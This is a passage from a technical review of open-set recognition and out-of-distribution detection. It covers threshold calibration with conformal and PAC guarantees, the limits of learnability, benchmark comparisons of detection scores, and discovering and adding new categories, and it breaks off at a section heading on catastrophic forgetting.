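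The target of 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. The true false alarm rate for any one set may be higher or lower, and Bates and colleagues show that it follows a known distribution, here Beta(10, 990). For 90% of calibration sets, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6%. The relative spread is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$ times the target, so halving it takes four times as many calibration inputs. To be at least 90% sure of staying under 1%, a designer can flag an input only when at most 5 of the 999 calibration inputs score as high. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for every target at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% assurance, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the system flags fewer inputs, including fewer unknown ones.

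Most flags can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. If 50 of 10,000 inputs are unknown and the system catches 40 of them, a false alarm rate of 1% adds about 100 wrong flags to the 40 correct ones, which matters if people have to review them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of wrong flags to a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though those p-values all depend on one calibration set.

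A small calibration set can still make the procedure useless. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. For 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs, so it will usually miss every member of a group of 50 unknowns. Sharing one calibration set across inputs also invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way of pooling p-values to test whether a batch contains any unknowns. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, the test's actual error rate is 20.5% when its nominal rate is 5%.

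### When the known data drift

The guarantee fails when new inputs from known categories stop being exchangeable with the calibration set, for example because a camera ages or customers start to phrase their requests differently. Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold sits at their 99th percentile. If drift raises all these scores by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate goes from 1% to about 9%. Drift that lowers these scores reduces the false alarm rate, but if it also lowers the scores of unknown inputs, the system misses more of them without any visible sign of a problem.

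*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that the ideal threshold for deciding whether a person is in a gallery of faces varies with the matching program, the operating conditions and demographics, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment.

Recalibrating on recent inputs is the natural remedy, but someone has to check that those inputs belong to known classes. Suppose 2% of the new calibration set consists of unknown inputs that score higher than every known one. A threshold that rejects the top 1% of scores then misses the lower-scoring half of the unknown inputs.

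### Why the guarantee does not cover missed unknowns

The conformal proof concerns only how a known input ranks among other known inputs, so the guarantee holds even if the novelty score is useless for detecting unknown ones. If the score is a random number, a system with a 1% false alarm target flags 1% of known inputs and also 1% of unknown ones. With a distance score, an unknown input whose embedding coincides with a class mean gets the lowest possible score, so the system will not flag it at any reasonable false alarm target.

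Moving the threshold only trades accepted unknowns for rejected known inputs. Catching more unknowns without rejecting more known inputs requires a better score. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, try to improve the score for unknown classes that an ordinary classifier confidently accepts because they resemble known ones. Their method bases the score on evidence for the class the classifier predicted, rather than using one general score, and it uses statistics from known examples only. On images of birds, aircraft and hard ImageNet classes, it substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting the same share of known inputs.

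### Stand-ins for the unknown classes

To estimate the detection rate, a designer needs examples that stand in for the unknowns. Pilarek and colleagues held out some of the people in their vein datasets for this purpose and tried a range of thresholds on the known and held-out people together. They mention choosing the threshold with the best AUROC or OSCR, but the AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve summarise performance across all thresholds, so neither can be used to choose one. They also mention limiting the share of stand-ins that the system accepts, which does determine a threshold. That limit holds for real unknowns only if they score like the stand-ins.

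In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues defend using stand-ins for unknown inputs as better than choosing the threshold on the test set. Their measure, operational open-set accuracy, requires researchers to fix the threshold before testing, using known inputs and a surrogate set of unknowns. A surrogate set can also guide other choices. For instance, *SmoothOperator* uses images from other datasets to choose how strongly its training method adjusts the labels.

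In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (February 2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues objected that results depend too much on which surrogate a researcher picks. They tuned several leading detectors on different surrogate sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The same detector's FPR@95 varied considerably with the surrogate, sometimes enough to change which detector performed best. Because the final threshold is recalculated for each test when measuring FPR@95, this variation comes from the detectors' other settings, such as the level at which they clip unusually large activations. A fixed threshold would add another source of error.

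Mondal and colleagues propose using only the original training data:

1. Leave out a few classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
3. Search for the detector settings that best separate the left-out classes from the others, on average over all the copies.
4. Use those settings with the original network.

Leaving out too few classes gives a narrow picture of what an unknown can be, while leaving out too many makes the copies unlike the original network. The method consistently beat two simpler substitutes, random noise images and training images with tiny adversarial changes, for detectors with many settings, but all three did about equally well for detectors with few. The method also requires training the network many times. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which concerns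 identifying radio transmitters, repeats the objection and describes the same remedy.

Left-out classes come from the same collection as the known ones, so they mostly represent near unknowns. Mondal and colleagues conjecture that a detector tuned on these hard cases will also catch easier ones. The catch-all experiments described earlier only partly support this, because training on near unknowns protected the digit classifier against far ones but hardly helped the object classifier.

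The criterion for choosing the threshold also matters. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) compares several criteria on three collections of plankton images. Criteria that treat each image separately could reject so many images of known species that the survey undercounted those species. The paper proposes a criterion that accounts for how rejections change the estimated make-up of the whole plankton community. Its advantage depended on the dataset and on how representative the validation images were. Sometimes a threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs was already close to the best. *PACO* (2026), a method for discovering new categories as data arrive, is based on the observation that different tasks can need very different thresholds. It sets them using small practice tasks built from the labelled examples.

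### A guarantee from contaminated data

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) obtained a guarantee on the detection rate in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the guarantee holds with high probability and within a stated margin. Their method needs a clean set of known inputs and an unlabelled set from actual use, in which a share $\alpha$ of the inputs belongs to unknown categories. The designer has to know $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it. In a survey of freshwater insects, one of their examples, biologists may have a fair idea of how many specimens belong to species outside the training data.

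Let $F_0(u)$, $F_a(u)$ and $F_m(u)$ be the shares of known, unknown and mixed inputs that score at or below $u$. The mixture satisfies $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$, so

$$F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

This is the share of unknown inputs that a threshold at $u$ would miss, calculated without identifying any of them. For example, suppose 10% of the mixed inputs are unknown, and 90% of the clean inputs and 82% of the mixed ones score below some threshold. The share missed is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1, or 10%. The method picks the highest threshold that keeps this estimate within a limit $q$, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

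Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies errors. If the 82% is off by half a percentage point, the estimated share missed is off by five points. The theorem therefore requires a lot of data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system detects at least a share $1-q-\epsilon$ of unknown inputs if each of the two sets has

$$n > \frac{(2-\alpha)^2}{2\,\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

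inputs. To guarantee 90% detection with 95% probability, using $q = \epsilon = 0.05$, each set needs about 315,000 inputs if a tenth of the mixture is unknown, and about 35 million if a hundredth is.

These bounds are loose, and the method did better than they require. In simulations with a target of 98%, it detected 97.5% of unknown inputs when the sets had 10,000 inputs each and 10% of the mixture was unknown. The false alarm rate was 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. With 100 inputs each and 1% of the mixture unknown, it detected 71%. On six standard datasets with a target of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% and were higher on images. The detection guarantee does not depend on the quality of the novelty score, so a poor score leads to more false alarms, whereas in the conformal case the guarantee covers false alarms and a poor score leads to more missed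 detections.

An upper bound on $\alpha$ is enough if unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones, but a loose bound can sharply raise the false alarm rate. When Liu and colleagues overstated $\alpha$ by one percentage point or less, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34. They had no method for estimating a bound that was certain to be at least $\alpha$.

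The guarantee also assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. Liu and colleagues say that this rules out adversarial settings, where someone can choose inputs to evade the detector. Nor does the guarantee cover a class that first appears after the threshold is set. Drift in the known inputs is also a problem, because the formula counts any difference between the clean and mixed sets as the effect of unknown classes.

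### When detection cannot be learned

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues showed that often no algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone, a result they extended in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). By their definition, an algorithm succeeds if, as the training data grow, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier in its family could achieve, for every distribution of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

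Overlap between known and unknown inputs is enough to make it impossible. Suppose a tenth of known inputs fall in a certain region. In one possible world, no unknown inputs ever arrive. In another, half of all inputs are unknown, and they all fall in that region. The classifier's total error is then:

| | No unknown inputs | Half the inputs unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the region | 0% | 50% |
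| Reject the region | 10% | 5% |

The best choice differs between the two worlds, but the training data are the same in both because they contain only known inputs. More training data would not help tell the two worlds apart, but unlabelled inputs from actual use would, since 55% of them would fall in the region in the second world and only 10% in the first. Liu and colleagues' method uses this kind of information.

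Fang and colleagues express the obstacle as a condition that must hold wherever detection is learnable. Let $\pi$ be the share of unknown inputs, and let $R^{\text{in}}$, $R^{\text{out}}$ and $R$ be a classifier's error on known inputs, on unknown inputs and overall. Then

$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where each infimum is the lowest error that any classifier $h$ in the family can reach. In other words, a single classifier has to be able to come as close as desired to the best result on both groups at once. In the second world, accepting the region gives no errors on known inputs and rejecting it gives none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. The best overall error is 5%, so the condition fails.

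Detection can fail even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. For example, a classifier that can only accept a single interval cannot accept known inputs at 1 and 3 while rejecting unknown ones at 2. For a simple case with finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Such a learner can succeed by accepting exactly the inputs it has seen and rejecting all others. This works as the amount of data grows without limit, but it is useless for photographs because a new picture of a known class is almost never identical to an old one.

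*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches less pessimistic conclusions by relaxing Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability, which requires a single amount of data to be enough for every distribution under consideration. If the amount can vary with the distribution, several of the negative results become positive. The designer then knows that enough data would produce a good detector, but not how much data is needed.

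## Do specialised methods beat a well-trained ordinary classifier?

No method is guaranteed to detect classes nobody has sampled, so methods have to be judged on benchmark results. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that most of the apparent lead that specialised methods had held for years over a plain softmax classifier disappeared once the plain classifier was trained equally well. Later tests have mostly supported this, but they also show that the best score depends on the dataset and on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

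### Accuracy and detection rise together

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They tested a small network on the field's standard small benchmarks, using plain softmax and two versions of ARPL, a reciprocal point method. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95. This is evidence against the concern that a very accurate classifier might be so specialised in its known classes that it handles everything else badly.

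This correlation is less informative than it looks, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from digits not seen in training, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, which has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. These differences would produce a correlation even if improving a classifier on any one dataset did not help it detect unknown classes.

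Results with a fixed set of unknowns are better evidence. Among ImageNet classifiers of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single family of networks, the ResNets, it was 0.99 and 1.00. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied almost nothing but the training:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC (max logit) |
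|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random alterations of the images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes, with a gradual start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together, but not in proportion. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully certain, added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC. The second row shows a gain of 13.4 points in accuracy but only 5.2 in AUROC. Higher accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the higher AUROC. Some training techniques improve the embedding in ways that help both classification and the detection of new categories, by different amounts.

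Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so they should assign low confidence to inputs from a new class. But calibration concerns only known inputs, so this explanation works only if the network treats unknown inputs like difficult known ones.

A second possible explanation is that the network learns to give doubtful images short embeddings, because a longer embedding reduces the training loss when the network is right but increases it when the network is wrong. Images of unknown classes often look doubtful, so their embeddings tend to be short too. During training, the embeddings of known classes grew much longer, while those of unknown classes grew less. The max logit preserves this difference in length, but softmax removes much of it.

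### How much of the gap was training

The table shows AUROC on the six standard benchmarks. The last column shows the better of the published results from two leading specialised methods, ARPL with artificial unknowns and OpenHybrid, which also models the distribution of known-class embeddings.

| Benchmark | Softmax, as published | Softmax, retrained | Max logit, retrained | Better specialised method |
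|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Six known objects, four unknown | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| Four known objects, 10 unknown | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Four known objects, 50 unknown | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 |
| Average | 79.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 93.9 |

The published baseline came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data, whereas Vaze and colleagues used 600. Better training accounts for almost 14 points of the 15.6-point average gain, and switching to the max logit accounts for less than 2. Papers that copied the old figures were comparing their methods with an undertrained network.

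Specialised methods also improved with the new training. ARPL with artificial unknowns rose to an average of 94.5%, practically the same as the max logit. OSRCI, which trains on generated images of unknown classes, rose from 80.8% to 86.6% but remained well below the plain classifier. OpenMax's published average, 79.3%, was barely above the undertrained baseline's.

These results show that many reported gains could have come from training alone, but not that specialised methods are useless. Vaze and colleagues conclude only that they lack the evidence to answer "no" to their subtitle's question of whether a good ordinary classifier is all you need.

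### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The standard benchmarks also leave unclear what makes a class new. Suppose a classifier is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle is a new class if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats, and you can't tell which from those two examples. In one benchmark the known classes are vehicles and the unknown ones include bees, porcupines and babies, so a detector could do well by responding to colours or backgrounds.

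Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from datasets whose classes all differ in the same way, such as by bird species, car model or aircraft variant. They also graded the unknown classes by similarity to the known ones. For birds, they compared 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour. For aircraft, easy unknowns come from manufacturers with no aircraft among the known classes, and the hardest are new variants within a known family. A fourth part covers ImageNet, with 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard unknown classes chosen by their distance from the known ones in its category tree.

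| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes, easy / hard | Max logit AUROC, easy / hard | ARPL AUROC, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 / 68 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

The max logit scores higher than ARPL on birds and aircraft, and ARPL scores slightly higher on ImageNet. Both score 5 to 9 points lower on the harder classes. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered scores by only about 0.6 points. Earlier papers had measured a test's difficulty by its "openness", which depends on the number of unknown classes but not on how similar they are to the known ones.

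### Where accuracy stops predicting detection

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested methods from both fields on each other's benchmarks. More accurate classifiers were again better at OOD detection on small datasets, but they were worse on large ones. This need not contradict the earlier ImageNet result, because OOD benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other collections, which can differ in style as well as content. Higher accuracy may help a classifier notice new categories but not other changes.

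The best specialised method in Wang and colleagues' comparison was Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on outlier images. It scored almost perfectly on the small OOD benchmarks but struggled on the large ones, where the max logit performed better. They attribute Outlier Exposure's success on the small benchmarks to outlier images that overlapped with the test images in embedding space, which is hard to arrange for a large and varied dataset.

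Results outside ordinary photographs suggest that the correlation between accuracy and open-set performance is also weak when accuracy is very high. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compares two networks that identify cows from pictures of their muzzles. Their accuracies were 99.5% and 99.9%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. When the threshold let through one in 1,000 images of unregistered animals, the networks correctly identified 93.6% and 96.1% of registered ones, a gap of 2.5 points.

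Novelty scores work poorly when the classifier is weak. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, accuracy on known seizure types ranged from 55% to 74%. The AUROC was 55% for softmax and 64% for the energy score, which combines all the logits instead of taking only the largest.

Detection can also improve while accuracy falls. The training method in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) separated unknown attacks from known traffic substantially better than every baseline, including OpenMax, but was less accurate on the known classes. A security team that worries mainly about new attacks might prefer this method, but would overlook it if they chose a classifier by accuracy.

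### Near and far unknowns on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores on networks trained in three ways. The easiest detection test used dog breeds as the known classes and categories such as vehicles, devices and food as the unknown ones. In the hardest, known and unknown classes came from the same broad groups. The table gives results for ordinary softmax training. "Correct at 1%" is the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly when it accepts 1% of unknown images.

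| Score | Far: AUROC | Far: correct at 1% | Far: correct at 10% | Near: AUROC | Near: correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.1% | 31.9% | 55.0% | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| Max logit | 96.9% | 50.3% | 65.6% | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 92.0% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 81.0% | 54.6% |
| Extreme Value Machine | 91.6% | 30.7% | 58.9% | 81.5% | 52.4% |

With far unknowns, the max logit and OpenMax are both clearly better than softmax, and OpenMax is the better of the two at the stricter threshold. With near unknowns, the methods differ by less than 3 points at the 10% threshold, and the max logit comes last despite having the highest AUROC. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that accept most unknown images, and it ignores whether an accepted image gets the right label. Bisgin and colleagues argue strongly against using it to compare open-set classifiers. They have a point,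 since someone relying on AUROC would pick the max logit in both tests.

These tests also show that when classifiers are trained on different tasks, the more accurate one is not necessarily better at detecting unknowns. The dog classifier was about 68% accurate and the other about 78%, yet the dog classifier's unknowns were easier to detect because they looked nothing like dogs.

Training on examples of unwanted classes helped most when the same classes appeared in the test. In the near test, equal-shares training raised the AUROC of softmax from 74% to 91% on new images of those classes, but only from 80% to 83% on classes absent from training. In the far test, equal-shares training combined with OpenMax reached a share correct at 0.1% of 36%, compared with 8% for plain softmax. The best settings for the scores that needed tuning differed across tests and kinds of training, so a setting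 that works well on one dataset may not work well on another.

The 2026 tests in *SmoothOperator* on birds, cars and aircraft show a similar change between near and far unknowns. Four specialised ways of training the embedding, each tested on three datasets, give 12 comparisons at each level of difficulty. Before the paper's own modification, the max logit had a higher AUROC than softmax in all 12 comparisons on the easy (far) unknowns, by 1.4 points on average. On the hard (near) unknowns, its AUROC was lower in 10 of the 12, though usually by less than a point.

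However, inputs that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect. In one test by Vaze and colleagues, a classifier trained on 100 kinds of object had an AUROC of 78% for detecting photographs of ten other kinds and 74% for detecting random noise.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) also contains the best recent evidence for specialised training. SpHOR, which arranges embeddings around class centres on a sphere, had an AUROC of 80.8% on easy unknown birds and 72.2% on hard ones using softmax scores, compared with 73.2% and 68.4% for an ordinary classifier. But these networks used images 224 pixels wide, and SpHOR classified only 77% of known birds correctly. The ordinary classifier of Vaze and colleagues, with 448-pixel images and different pretraining, had an accuracy of 86% and AUROCs of 88.3% and 79.3%, higher than any result for birds in *SmoothOperator*. *SmoothOperator* shows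 that specialised training helps with small images, but does not test whether it still helps with larger ones.

### Logits against distances

The max logit works well if unknown images have short embeddings, but this is not always the case. PostMax, a later method, divides the max logit by the embedding's length because its developers observed that unknown images had longer embeddings in large networks. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that the two observations conflict and find no consistent pattern. If unknown images have shorter embeddings, PostMax's division makes detection worse.

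They suggest that each score discards useful information. In a logit, features with weights near zero hardly count, however unusual their values are. Distance from a class mean counts those features but ignores which features matter for the class. COSTARR uses both kinds of information. It joins the features before and after weighting into one vector, measures its cosine similarity to the average vector of the predicted class, and multiplies the result by a rescaled max logit.

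Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the benefit of COSTARR with one ImageNet class. Images from that class had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit. Their average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37 respectively. Across five pretrained networks and several sets of unknown images, COSTARR significantly outperformed earlier methods, including PostMax.

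Combining the two kinds of information does not produce a winner everywhere. Huo and colleagues, whose wildlife method compares class means with a classifier's probabilities, tested nine scores on African and Swedish animals:

| Score | AUROC, African | Rank | AUROC, Swedish | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostMax | 94.2% | 1 | 80.6% | 7 |
| Class means and classifier agree | 93.4% | 3 | 95.4% | 2 |
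| Softmax | 93.1% | 5 | 91.2% | 6 |
| NNGuide | 92.9% | 7 | 97.8% | 1 |
| OpenMax | 92.5% | 8 | 91.6% | 4 |

NNGuide, which weights the classifier's score by similarity to confidently classified training images, swapped ranks with PostMax between the African and Swedish tests. Both tests used the same frozen image encoder and nearly the same unknown species, so the change came mainly from the known classes and the small classifier trained on them. The top eight scores were within 2 points of one another in the harder African test but spanned more than 20 points in the Swedish test.

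The number of known classes seems to matter as well. In figures collected by Vaze and colleagues, the max logit scored 95.1% against 93.3% for Mahalanobis distance with ten known classes, but 80.8% against 84.1% with 100. The Mahalanobis results came from other papers, so differences in the networks could explain part of this reversal. In Müller and Hein's larger comparison, which used the same 44 ImageNet classifiers for every score, Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings was clearly better than the max logit on average. Without data from the intended use, a designer has little reason to trust any single ranking.

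### When an "unknown" class is already familiar

All these tests assume that the unknown classes are new to the network. Pretraining can break that assumption, because the pretraining data may include some of those classes. A Vision Transformer was one exception to the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet. It had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that included some of the "unknown" categories.

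Such familiarity can make detection look easier than it would be for a truly new class. A network trained to tell zebras from horses already has features for stripes, so a zebra will look unusual even when horses are the classifier's only known class. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra training classes showed that additional features can bring a large benefit.

Benchmarks can limit how much a network learns about the unknown classes before the test by controlling its training data. Classifiers for birds, cars or aircraft usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues instead pretrained on Places, a collection of scenes, without labels. *SmoothOperator* also uses Places, but with the scene labels. Places is only a partial safeguard, since its street scenes contain cars. Bisgin and colleagues trained their own networks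 for each test and kept the unknown classes out of training altogether.

Neither approach works for a model pretrained on billions of web images, because nobody has a full list of what it was trained on. The wildlife test has this problem because its encoder, BioCLIP 2, is a vision-language model trained on pictures of organisms and their names. Some of the test images came from TreeOfLife, the collection used to train the BioCLIP models. The small classifier on top of the encoder was not trained on the "unknown" giraffes and zebras, but the encoder almost certainly was trained on pictures of both animals. Huo and colleagues did guard against a different leak by grouping near-identical images to keep copies of training pictures out of the test.

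Miller and colleagues made classes unknown to CLIP by removing their names from its list of possible answers, so a class counted as unknown whether or not CLIP had seen it in training. CLIP had very probably seen most of these objects during pretraining, yet most of the wrong answers it was forced to give still passed the softmax threshold. Having seen an object in training therefore does not ensure that a model will reject it when its label is missing.

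That result applies to the common case in which a user's list is incomplete. It is much weaker evidence about categories that did not exist when the pretraining data were collected, because the model may lack both the label and the features for them.

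## How does a system learn the categories it has flagged?

A system learns from the inputs it has rejected by collecting them, sorting them into groups, getting names for the groups, adding the new classes to its classifier and recalculating its thresholds. Bendale and Boult's experiments skipped the grouping and naming. The drone study by Liu and colleagues automates the grouping, so it can illustrate the whole cycle.

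### Pooling and grouping

Liu and colleagues trained a network on radio signals from 18 types of drone and held back six other types as unknown classes. The system rejects a signal if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class exceeds that class's three-standard-deviation threshold. The distance is calculated with a separate covariance matrix for each class. A chart of the results shows that the system separated most unknown signals from known ones, but the study gives no overall detection rate or false alarm rate.

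Rejected signals enter a candidate pool. Once the pool is large enough, the program clusters it with two methods, trying a range of cluster numbers for each. The k-means method places $k$ centres, assigns every signal to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its signals and repeats until the assignments settle. The other method fits $k$ normal distributions. The program rates each result with the score

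$$Q = 0.4\,S + 0.3\,\frac{CH}{1000} + \frac{0.2}{1+DB} + 0.1\,V$$

Here $S$, $CH$ and $DB$ are three standard indices that compare how compact the clusters are with how far apart they are, and $V$ is the share of the variance that the clusters explain. K-means scored highest, at 0.770, against 0.682 for the normal distributions. More than half of the K-means score came from $CH$, which was about 1,400. This index grows roughly in proportion to the number of signals even if their arrangement stays the same, so these weights may not suit a much larger or smaller pool.

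The winning clusters had a purity of 92%, meaning that 92% of the signals belonged to the most common drone type in their cluster. Splitting a class does not lower purity, which would be 100% if every signal had its own cluster. Two of the six unknown types were each split across two clusters. Liu and colleagues suggest that one type split because hovering, recording and navigating produce different signals, and the other because of changes in the surroundings or the radio channel.

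The program also discards clusters whose purity is too low. This works in an experiment, but calculating purity requires the true labels, which nobody has for drones that are really unknown.

### Discovering categories with the help of known ones

Category discovery groups unlabelled inputs with the help of labelled examples from known classes, which indicate how large and varied a category tends to be. Clustering the rejected inputs alone ignores this information. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes two main versions. Novel category discovery assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class, while generalised category discovery allows a mixture of known and new classes. The generalised version suits a pool of rejected inputs better, because the pool usually contains some known-class inputs that were flagged by mistake.

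Vaze, Han and colleagues introduced the second version in *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022). They adjusted a pretrained image network to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of the same image and for images with the same label. They then ran k-means, keeping labelled images in the cluster for their class but letting unlabelled images join any cluster.

The table shows accuracy on unlabelled images when the program was given the true number of classes. The researchers calculated accuracy using the pairing of clusters with true classes that gave the highest score. The last column shows the program's estimate of the total number of classes when it was not given that number.

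| Images | Accuracy, known classes | Accuracy, new classes | Known + new classes | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 97.9% | 88.2% | 5 + 5 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 76.2% | 66.5% | 80 + 20 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50 + 50 | 109 |
| Birds | 56.6% | 48.7% | 100 + 100 | 231 |
| Cars | 57.6% | 29.9% | 98 + 98 | 230 |
| Dried plants | 51.0% | 27.0% | 341 + 342 | 520 |

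Accuracy is lower on new classes throughout, and much lower for cars and plants. A rival method that trained an ordinary classification layer did even worse on new classes of car, with 18.6% accuracy, compared with 70.5% on known ones. He et al. report that many later methods are still biased towards known classes.

To estimate the number of classes, the program clusters all the images with different values of $k$, the number of clusters, and keeps the value that best reproduces the labelled classes. If $k$ is too low, some labelled classes merge, and if it is too high, some split. The method works only if the new classes are about as finely divided as the known ones.

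The errors are proportionally larger when only the new classes are counted. For plants, the estimated total is 24% too low, but 341 of the species were already known, so the estimate implies only 179 new species when there were 342. For cars, it implies 132 new classes when there were 98. *CiPR* (2023) describes a method that produces estimates of similar quality 40 to 150 times faster.

There may be no single correct number of categories. Vaze and colleagues point out that the same photographs of cars could be sorted by manufacturer, model or variant, and only the labels determine which system applies. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) objects that the field has never settled what a "category" is, which matters when new data are divided more or less finely than the training data.

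### Naming the groups that matter

A group of similar inputs still needs a name. In *Knowledge is Never Enough*, Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2019) built a robot that submitted its picture of an unfamiliar object to Google Image Search. A person corrected the suggested name if necessary, and the robot then downloaded training images under that name.

People cannot check every group, and not every group should become a new class. The formal theories of novelty by Boult and colleagues help separate these cases by distinguishing novelty in the world, novelty in what the sensors record, and what the system itself judges to be new. They call a missed unknown an "ignored" novelty and a false alarm a "faux" one. A change that the sensors do not register is "imperceptible", and no threshold can detect it.

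A system can use regret, or lost performance, to judge which novelties are worth learning. In a cart-and-pole simulation, changing the pushing strength rarely caused regret, but adding a constant sideways force did. The force changed which push was correct, so the controller did worse the more the force differed from what its calculations assumed.

Likewise, a new drone flight mode makes no difference to a system that only identifies drone models, but it could matter to one that has to recognise when a drone is filming. However, regret is hard to use for deciding what to label first, because calculating it requires knowing the right answer.

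### Adding a class without changing the network

If the network stays fixed, old and new embeddings remain comparable, and adding a class only requires calculating its statistics. For a class with $n$ examples and mean $\mu$, one more example with embedding $z$ changes the mean to $(n\mu + z)/(n+1)$. This update doesn't require the earlier examples or change the means of other classes.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, extend this to covariance matrices. For each class, their system stores the number of images, the mean and a matrix describing the spread around the mean. It adds these matrices to get a covariance shared by all classes, so a new class also improves the estimates for old ones. In a test that added 200 classes in ten stages, average accuracy was 78.7% when each class used only its own covariance, 85.2% with the shared one and 86.6% with a mixture of the two.

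The complete system also uses CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. Across nine datasets, its final accuracy averaged 80.6%, compared with 72.4% for plain class means in the same embedding space. All ten stages of the 200-class test took under three minutes on one graphics card, while two methods that adapt the model took 29 and 40 minutes. None of these tests included unknown inputs, so they do not measure how well rejection works as the list of classes grows.

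A frozen network may lack the features that distinguish the new classes. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Prototype Calibration* (2023) reports that, with few examples per new class, frozen networks that classified by class means had adequate overall accuracy but did poorly on the new classes. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness when old classes dominate the average.

### Catastrophic forgetting

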